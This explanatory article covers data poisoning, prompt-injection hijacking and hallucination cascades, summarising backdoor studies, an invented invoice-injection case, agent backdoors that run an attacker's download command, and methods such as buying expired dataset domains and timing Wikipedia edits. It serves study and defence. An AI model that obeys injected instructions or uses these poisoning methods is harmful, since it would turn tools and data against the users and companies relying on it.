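# Data poisoning, model hijacking and hallucination cascades in deployed AI systems

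## What are data poisoning, model hijacking and hallucination cascades?

Data poisoning, model hijacking and hallucination cascades are three ways a deployed AI system can go wrong. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters training data so that the model later behaves as that person wants. In model hijacking, someone makes a trained model perform a task or follow an instruction that its owner and user did not choose. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. In a hallucination cascade, later steps or other AI systems take such a statement as true and make further errors because of it. Poisoning and hijacking need an attacker, but a cascade can begin with either an attack or an ordinary mistake.

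An invented example helps distinguish the three failures. A wholesale company's purchasing department uses an AI assistant that reads incoming email, searches the company's contracts and price lists, drafts replies and prepares payments to suppliers. Where each failure occurs depends on how the assistant is built and what it processes during a working day.

### From training data to a working assistant

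A developer, not the wholesaler, built the language model at the centre of the wholesaler's assistant, in two broad stages. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. The training software keeps adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which output follows from which input. The weights store whatever the model retains from the text. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards agency NIST, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of computing power. No staff can read that much, so developers collect text automatically from across the internet.

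Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In the recipe that Vassilev and colleagues outline, people write a fairly small set of ideal answers and compare the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then pushes the model toward the kinds of outputs people preferred. Developers now also train models on tasks whose results a program can check. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) credit such targeted training with much of the recent progress in planning and tool use.

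After post-training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The context, which is all the text the model receives as input at a given moment, changes from one request to the next. The wholesaler's programmers put standing instructions there (the system prompt), and the employee's request goes in after them. In retrieval, a search program picks relevant passages out of the company's contracts and adds them to the context, so that the model can answer questions about documents that were not in its training data. With saved memory, the software stores notes from earlier sessions, for instance that a certain supplier delivers only on Tuesdays, and returns them to the context when they seem useful. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk by a co-lead of the agent security work at the non-profit foundation OWASP, describes an industry drive to adapt systems through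 memory instead of retraining. This moves risks from a controlled training process into daily operation.

Because the assistant can send mail and prepare payments, it is an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools over several steps. Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model with two layers of software around it. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input, while the scaffold supplies tools, memory and other services. Together they run a loop of planning, acting and observing. When an employee asks the assistant to settle an invoice, it may look up the contract, find the payment terms, compare the amounts and write a payment order. The result of each step enters the context for the next.

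### Three places where things go wrong

Corruption can enter this arrangement through the weights, through the text that the model reads while working, or through the model's own earlier output.

Data poisoning corrupts the weights. The attacker only has to get text into the material that a developer will collect. They never touch the wholesaler's computers and may not know that the company exists. Publishers of training datasets sometimes release a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Attackers can also target post-training, since developers may gather example answers and ratings from large numbers of outside contributors. An attacker can also skip the data and offer a ready-made model that is already corrupted, which the NIST taxonomy lists separately as model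 poisoning.

A model with poisoned weights can seem normal. The attacker may have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular word, string or situation. The purchasing assistant could handle thousands of invoices correctly, then approve any amount when a certain odd phrase appears. Experiments are needed to establish how much poisoned data this takes. Many companies build on the same few models, so one successful poisoning can affect all of them, and the wholesaler cannot remove it by cleaning its own files. Accidental errors in training data also end up in the weights and cause wrong answers, but they do not count as poisoning because nobody chose those answers.

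The most common form of model hijacking works through the text a model reads. For example, a stranger sends the purchasing department an invoice with an instruction in small print for any AI system handling the message to forward the supplier list to an outside address. When an employee asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's mail, the assistant also forwards the list. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instructions in an email, file or web page instead of giving them to the assistant directly.

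This happens because the programmers' instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's invoice all reach the model as one stream of tokens, with no separate channel to mark which of them carries authority. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. The consequences are larger with an agent because the attacker can use its permissions. The stranger cannot open the supplier list directly but can get the assistant to open it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of seventeen threats to agents, uses the older security term "confused deputy" for this situation.

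An attacker can also plant a false statement without any instructions. If a company's document store contains a doctored price list, the assistant will retrieve it into its context and quote the wrong price. This is answer-time poisoning, which changes what the model reads but not its weights. Saved memory can make the effect last. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory lists chartered flights as free, and unauthorised bookings then go through without payment.

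A hallucination cascade starts with an error in the model's own output and needs no action by an outsider. For example, the assistant summarises a contract that allows thirty days for payment and writes "sixty days". The summary is now part of the context, so at the next step the assistant schedules the payment for day 55. It also saves the sixty-day term as a note on the supplier, and a month later a second agent uses that note to forecast the company's cash flow. Every step after the first is reasonable given the one before it, so the chain is hard to spot from inside the system. Models also tend to continue in line with their own earlier output, including its mistakes (self-conditioning), which can add new errors to the inherited one.

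How far such a chain runs depends largely on how soon something contradicts it. Reid and colleagues contrast software engineering, where programs can check the output and errors surface quickly, with long-range planning, where there is no right answer to check the plan against and early errors compound over every later step. The wholesaler's sixty-day figure would probably go uncorrected until the supplier sent a reminder, while a false note about a supplier's reliability might never be corrected.

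Security research has paid uneven attention to the three places. Vassilev and colleagues cover poisoning and injection at length, but their taxonomy omits accidental cascades because it leaves out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. One incident can still involve several places. A hijacking email might get the assistant to save a false bank account number in its memory, and weeks of payments and reports could then rely on that number. It is useful to know where the corruption is because the company can delete a document or a memory entry in a minute, while bad weights require retraining or a different model, and a cascade leaves traces in every record that later steps wrote.

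### Rival meanings of "hijacking"

The term "hijacking" has no settled meaning. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post from January 2025, classes agent hijacking as one type of indirect prompt injection. A later post from the same centre, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, treats the two terms as synonyms. OWASP uses "agent hijacking" more loosely, to include attacks through poisoned memory or a poisoned document database. Some academic papers reserve "model hijacking" for a training-time attack in which poisoned data gives a model a second task unknown to its owner.

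"Prompt injection" can be a broader term than any of these. OWASP ranked it first for the third year in a row in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines it to include input from legitimate as well as malicious users, if that input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. An employee who gets the purchasing assistant to write a birthday poem could meet that definition without hijacking the model.

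LLMjacking (from LLM, large language model) is the theft of paid access to language models, and it differs from model hijacking despite the similar name. Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024) reported that researchers at the security firm Sysdig had caught intruders who used stolen credentials to reach language models and aimed eventually to sell the access to other criminals. The thief runs up usage on someone else's account, but the theft by itself does not corrupt the model or the answers its rightful users get.

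### OWASP's two kinds of cascade

OWASP's threat catalogue gives two accounts of the hallucination cascade that do not quite agree. The introduction to its threat model says that cascading hallucinations occur when an agent "generates inaccurate information", which its memory, its tools or its exchanges with other agents then reinforce over a series of decisions. In its example, which involves no attacker, one agent mistakes an anomalous financial transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it. The formal entry, T5, "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", covers people who exploit the tendency of models to produce plausible falsehoods. All four of its scenarios begin with an attacker, who might feed false product details to a sales agent or a false treatment guideline to a medical one.

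On that second reading, the category is hard to tell from memory poisoning, which has its own entry, T1. False product details build up in the sales agent's long-term memory much as the false pricing rule did in the travel agent's. The difference matters for defence because a self-made error, unlike an attack, has no entry point to close. The introduction's account is more useful, and it does not rule out cascades that an attacker starts. In both cases, as OWASP describes the mechanism, a single agent can reinforce a falsehood by reviewing its own work or recalling its own notes, and a group of agents can do so by passing messages to one another.

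"Cascading failure" comes from a different OWASP list, the Top 10 for agentic applications, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced in December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Their post describes the entry, ASI08, in one line as false signals that spread through automated pipelines with growing impact. Sotiropoulos defines it more fully as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across interlinked agents and does more harm as one autonomous action leads to another. In the example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack, either because it hallucinates or because someone injected the alert. Defence agents downstream accept the alert and run their automated procedures, and the organisation shuts down its own systems although there is no real threat.

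Cascading hallucination and cascading failure overlap, but neither category contains the other. An agent that keeps returning to its own wrong note is an example of cascading hallucination involving only one agent. If a crashed tool stalls a chain of agents, that would be a cascading failure even though it involves no false statement.

### What an attack success rate measures

Studies of poisoning and hijacking usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. This rate depends on how testers count attempts. In hijacking tests that NIST described, an agent working on a user's legitimate task encountered data containing an attack that directed it to perform a malicious one. The testers counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the malicious task. They ran five such tasks against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet,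 an Anthropic model from October 2024 that is now several generations old. The average success rate was 57%, and it rose to 80% when they tried each attack 25 times.

Repetition matters because a model's output varies from one run to the next. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works one time in ten therefore has about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries. If every case had the same 57% success rate, the chance over 25 tries would be almost 100%. NIST measured 80%, which implies that the cases differed a good deal, with some attacks succeeding easily and others hardly ever. The five tasks also differed in severity, from sending an innocuous email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

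The choice of attack can change the measured success rate even more. Against the same model, the strongest attack already in the test set succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest one the testers developed specifically for that model succeeded 81% of the time. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack, and a low success rate is weak evidence that a system is secure until someone has tried one.

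*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. First, the rates must estimate comparable quantities. Studies of AI attacks often fail this condition, for instance by comparing one try with the best of many, which is like comparing a new medical treatment's two-year survival rate with the old one's three-year rate. Second, the measurement must be valid, which depends heavily on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A program that only searches the output for certain words may count successes that a careful reader would reject. If two papers report success rates of 90% and 40% for two models, those rates don't show which model is safer unless the papers used the same goals, number of tries and standard of success. A cascade that starts by accident has no success rate because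 there are no attempts to count, so researchers have to record how often errors arise and how far they travel.

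## How does poisoned training data change a model?

Poisoned text changes a model in the same way as any other training text. Each time the model predicts a next token, the training software calculates a penalty called the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and almost 14 when *p* is one in a million. The software then calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

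Text the model predicted poorly produces the largest corrections during training. In a standard language model, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The push is largest when the model gave the token almost no chance and near zero when it gave the token a probability close to 1.

Suppose that 250 documents among many millions contain a strange word that is always followed by German text. When the model trains on the first of these, it gives German a tiny probability, so training adjusts the weights sharply to make German more likely. Later documents correct the effects of this adjustment on unrelated text, but almost no clean document contains the strange word, so the link between the word and German remains mostly intact. Each further poisoned document strengthens the link until the model predicts German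 after the word. Clean text makes the poisoned documents a smaller share of the data but doesn't contradict the link, whereas many clean documents would contradict a false claim about vaccines.

This account explains why a rare pattern can survive in a huge collection. It doesn't predict how many documents an attacker needs, so researchers have had to learn that by deliberately poisoning models.

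### Lower quality, false beliefs and backdoors

The crudest kind of poisoning makes a model worse at everything. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched pairs of language models, one on clean text and one on text with a controlled share of corrupted tokens, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, or roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share of the data.

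The exponent *a* determines how much a developer gains by filtering. Halder and colleagues prove that *a* should generally be 2 if the training objective depends smoothly on ε. Corruption then shifts the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and because the loss is flat around its lowest point, a small shift raises the loss by only about ε². But the exponents for their language models were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

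One suggested cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the signal. Limiting the influence of these examples loses some of that signal, but admitting them also lets in more poison. In a simplified, exactly solvable regression problem, this trade-off makes the damage scale with the amount of poison raised to an exponent. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the amount of data grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, and 2 − 2/*q* when data are ample, where *q* measures how quickly examples become rarer as they become more extreme. For *q* = 4, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2. If a developer removes nine tenths of the poison, the damage falls a hundredfold at an exponent of 2, about 32-fold at 3/2, and less than fivefold at 2/3. It remains a hypothesis that this explanation extends to real language models.

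An attacker can also target what a model says about one subject. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), an entry on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, summarises one such experiment, which Alber, Yang and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They planted false medical information in The Pile, a widely used training dataset. The attack had no trigger, so any user who asked about the subject could get the false information.

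Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* describes an experiment in which a team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The team used 2,000 generated articles, which cost US$5, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reported that more than 7% of the answers at this poisoning level contained incorrect information, but this figure is hard to interpret without a clean model's error rate. TechSpot also reported that the poisoned models produced more harmful content on medical subjects the team had not targeted.

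*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned models scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so ordinary testing would have missed the change. Alber and colleagues therefore built a screen that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Its F1 score, which combines that catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. The screen does not repair the model's weights, and it needs a reliable database for the subject, which many fields outside medicine lack.

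A backdoor is hard to notice because the model misbehaves only when a trigger is present in the input. In the 2017 BadNets experiments, a backdoored image classifier recognised stop signs correctly unless they had a small sticker on them.

### 250 documents and 72 models

Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by the share of the training data the attacker controls, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. On this view, large models are fairly safe because the attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training data grows.

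Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for making the best use of computing power, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The training data for each size contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which brought the total to 24 combinations. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the random choices in a training run), for 72 models in all.

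Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, explains that gibberish is easy to measure in a model that has only been pretrained. Many behaviours that are more harmful, such as writing insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

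To measure success, Souly and colleagues let each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. They treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since at that level the text had visibly broken down. With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed at every size. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The arithmetic for the 13-billion-weight model is:

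250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the 600-million-weight model, the same 420,000 tokens made up 0.0035% of the training data, about 22 times their share of the larger model's data. This difference barely affected the attack's success, which was nearly the same for models that had processed the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean data.

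The four model sizes responded more alike to 500 poisoned documents than to 250. In Anthropic's charts, with 500 documents, perplexity rose steeply in all four sizes between about a quarter and a little over half of the way through training. With 250, the smallest model changed only after about three quarters of its training, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest. For a model that small, 250 documents may be close to the minimum needed for the attack to work.

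### Other behaviours and later training

Gibberish is simple to plant because the model only has to stop writing sensibly. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point with poisoned text mixed in. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had processed. Strings that looked similar to the trigger rarely set off the backdoor.

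Training software processes text in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the poisoned behavior. They suspect that the effect depends on how many separate weight adjustments involve poison, so fifty examples in one batch would teach the model less than fifty spread across many. A real attacker's documents would normally be scattered through the data, so if this hypothesis is right, the attacker would need fewer of them.

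The pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. In a language-switching test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold increase in data adds only a few poisoned examples. The team acknowledges that other formulas could fit the same results.

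The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only when the training settings are fixed. In the GPT-3.5 test, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate (how far the weights move at each adjustment) cut the number from 90 to 20. An outside attacker cannot choose the learning rate and usually will not know it.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but at very different speeds. In Pythia, the language switch faded slowly over more than 1,700 further training steps, and the speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them. In the fine-tuned Llama, when all the poison came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. The team also imitated safety training by teaching the backdoored models to answer German questions in English,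 the opposite of the planted behaviour. The success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5. The study shows that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor during pretraining, but not that the backdoor would still work in a finished assistant.

Two other groups have found thresholds in fine-tuning. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, paired harmful questions that ended in a trigger word with the single-word answer "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers. Above about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights answered "Sure" to nearly every triggered question and often went on to give the harmful answer. The threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 also learned to answer "Sure", but it generally didn't go on to give the harmful answer.

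Installing a behaviour that involves tools took far more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who trains and publishes a model for others to download. The resulting agent works normally until the system date reaches a chosen year, then also uploads the user's credentials while carrying out ordinary requests. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights in 161 runs, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, whatever their share of the data, and installation became common at about 1,000.

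Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with identical data and almost identical final losses had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Clean examples still had an effect, because they taught the model when not to produce the backdoored behavior. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. The need for clean examples would hardly constrain an attacker who poisons web text for pretraining, since clean text always dominates there.

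### A backdoor that survives post-training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poison from pretraining can still control a finished agent. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to post-train each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the same backdoor can deliver different attacks later.

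The team compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some contained an invented conversation in which a user's message includes the trigger and the assistant replies with the malicious command. Others stated a rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix which mentions that a certain kind of file location calls for that command. An AI model wrote the documents on thousands of technical topics and in dozens of styles, so that the link between the trigger and the command was the main thing they had in common.

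There were also two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that almost never appears in normal text, so the attacker must later put it where the agent will read it, for instance on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular company. Employees of that company would include such paths in their everyday requests, so the attacker would not need to do anything more.

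The table shows Hu and colleagues' results for the rule-stating documents after all post-training. It lists how often a single try produced the malicious command and how often at least one of 32 tries on the same request did.

| Weights | Company path, single try | Company path, any of 32 | Rare string, single try | Rare string, any of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
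| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The 32-try rate is more relevant to an attacker who can wait, since a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times. The single-try rate is closer to the risk one user faces on one request. Both rates are averages, and individual training runs differed widely. Across three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model, the 32-try rate for company paths ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. For the 4-billion-weight model, the range was 87.9% to 96.7%.

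Post-training exposed the backdoor more than it removed it. For the largest model and the company-path trigger, the 32-try rate averaged 30.2% right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. It rose to 92.0% after training on example answers, then was 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. These results are consistent with the near-total loss of the backdoor in Souly's Pythia test, because Souly and colleagues trained directly against the planted behaviour, which a developer can do only after discovering it, whereas Hu and colleagues used general training data unrelated to the backdoor.

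Demonstrations worked much less well than stated rules. At 4 billion weights, they produced a 32-try rate of 3.2% with company paths and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues think that a demonstration teaches a way of replying, which clean conversations later overwrite, while a stated rule becomes something like a fact that the model can apply in formats the poison never showed. They have not tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results on new file paths. Success was nearly the same on paths that had appeared in the poison (92.2%) and on paths that had not (92.0%), so the model had picked up the general pattern. The greater success of stated rules is a problem for developers who filter training data, because ordinary prose is harder to pick out than a fake transcript.

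The command is unlikely to have appeared by accident. Models trained without poison never produced it, and after post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size.

### Count or percentage?

The evidence suggests that a backdoor's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The number needed varies widely with the behaviour. About 50 examples were enough to teach a fine-tuned model to say "Sure", and 250 documents made a pretrained model write gibberish, but a hidden upload needed 750 to 1,000 fine-tuning examples. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents at all three model sizes, the finished agents never ran the malicious command.

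Hu and colleagues' lowest poisoning rate for the full 100-billion-token dataset was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens spread over 2,500 short documents. That is closer to the volume Souly's team used, which was 420,000 tokens in 250 documents. With the rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and it ran the command in about 0.07% of individual tries. Souly's models broke down strongly on a similar amount of poison, but their behaviour was far simpler, and Souly's team measured average text quality before any post-training. A similar volume of poison can therefore have a detectable effect in both settings, but the results do not establish a common threshold.

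A smaller set of runs by Hu and colleagues fits the constant-count rule poorly. They put 50,000 rule-stating documents with the rare-string trigger into training data that grew with the model, from 15 billion to 40 billion to 100 billion tokens. The 32-try rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. The rates should be similar if only the count mattered, and the last should be the highest if larger models were more vulnerable. But each figure comes from a single training run, and other runs varied widely, so chance may explain much of the pattern.

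It is still unclear whether planting a false belief in a model takes a fixed number of poisoned articles or a fixed share of the training data. TechSpot quotes an estimate by Alber and colleagues that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under US$100. That is 20 times the 2,000 articles in their experiment, for 20 times as many tokens, so the estimate assumes that the effect depends on the share. If false beliefs behaved like backdoors, 2,000 articles would be enough. A fixed share seems the better guess, because the amount of accurate text about vaccines grows with the dataset and counteracts the false articles. No one has yet varied the number and the share separately for medical misinformation, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors that trigger gibberish.

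Even an attack that needs few poisoned documents takes effort, because most planted text never reaches the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attacker using web comments would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 documents into the training data.

### What no one has tested at frontier scale

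The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, and the largest that went through full agent training had 4 billion. The most capable commercial models are far larger. NIST's taxonomy cites a dataset of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. If 420,000 poisoned tokens were still enough at that scale, they would make up about 0.000004% of the dataset, roughly one fortieth of the smallest share Souly and colleagues tested. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues, and whether it holds for behaviours such as inserting flaws into code or bypassing safety training.

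There are reasons to expect either outcome. The main results of Hu and colleagues suggest that size makes the problem worse, because all three models trained on the same clean text and the same poison, and the larger ones kept the backdoor better. But their post-training used about 144,000 example conversations, about 9,400 preference pairs and 200 terminal tasks, which is small by commercial standards. Commercial developers also often add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and its effect on poison is unknown. Cost limits what researchers can check, since a single pretraining run of the 4-billion-weight model occupied 16 high-end chips for four and a half days, and the team could afford only one run at each of the lower poisoning rates.

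The planted behaviours were also simple to describe: gibberish, a change of language, or a fixed command. A coding agent that adds a different, subtle weakness to each program it edits would be more useful to an attacker and harder to spot. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining data can plant a behaviour like this, which requires more than repeating a memorised string.

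## How does poisoned text reach deployed systems, and where has it happened?

Researchers who study poisoning usually add the poisoned text to the training data themselves. An outside attacker has to get it past the people and programs that select the data, often without knowing which pages a developer will collect or when. The attacker can instead plant false text where a finished system will look things up. Most of the recent documented cases worked this way, although press reports often describe them as poisoned training data.

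### Pages that change after someone has checked them

The domain-buying attack mentioned earlier works because people may download a dataset's images years after its publisher listed their addresses, and by then some of the domain names have expired. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the person training a model gets a different image from the one the publisher saw.

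Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains and found that US$60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the some 400 million captioned images on the list. COYO-700M, a newer list, took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022 an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than US$1,000.

An attack on an old list matters only if people still use the list to download images. To find out, the team bought six domains listed in each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and training an image-recognition model on the altered dataset. The model gave a chosen picture the label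 they wanted in 60% of tests.

Attackers need a different approach for Wikipedia, because volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which for the English edition begin on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can use the previous snapshot to estimate when it will copy a given article. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict that moment to within half an hour. A false edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

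The researchers used their prediction errors and the speed of past corrections to estimate that an attacker could get false edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles into a snapshot. Across the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive accounts to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

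The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the domain attack. In one older dataset, a single domain had changed both its owner and its images, but the buyer was a speculator showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M. After they told the maintainers about the attack, six datasets began to include hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject any image that has changed.

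### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker can avoid both buying domains and timing edits by posting comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* breaks the chance that a comment ends up in training data into three factors:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

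About one attempt in 750 would succeed. The biggest obstacle is that few pages accept comments. Filters are almost as big an obstacle, because they discard pages that look like spam, are not in English or score low for quality. Graf and colleagues measured this on stored copies of web pages, replacing existing comments with their own text, and posted nothing on live sites. Some of those sites probably block automated posting, which would lower the estimate. Advertisements failed completely as a route, because crawlers usually save the page source, which does not include the advertiser's text.

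Many developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed the kind of strange strings that trigger gibberish, but the substance of about two thirds of the planted false claims survived.

Poisoned text may have little effect even when it gets into the training data. The team trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, their largest model, at 1.3 billion weights, chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary post-training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for backdoored agents. A mild preference may be easier to train away than a rule tied to a trigger, but the experiments differ in too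 many other ways to be sure.

### Feedback, contractors and tampered models

Some systems keep learning from the people who use them. Gmail's spam filter, for example, learns partly from users marking messages as "not spam", which spammers with accounts can also do. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that groups of spammers had reported huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that attackers tried to change a deployed model's weights, but his account doesn't include a measure of how far they succeeded.

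Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous case but a less clear example of data poisoning, although writers on AI security often cite it as one. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day users had it posting racist abuse. The company took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability. Some of the worst posts came from users who told the bot to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft never published a technical account that would show whether Tay's weights had changed, so we know only that users could control what it posted.

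A dishonest contractor who writes or rates example answers for post-training would not have to get past a crawler or a spam filter, and would be adding to a much smaller dataset than pretraining uses. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, about 50 examples were enough to produce the simplest behaviour. But the developer knows who its contractors are and can compare their work. None of the cases documented here involves a dishonest contractor.

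An attacker can also publish a model that is already poisoned, as in the SilentCall experiment. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this by editing the weights of an open model so that it gave the wrong name for the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a public library of models, under a name one letter short of the real developer's.

### Poisoning the answer instead of the model

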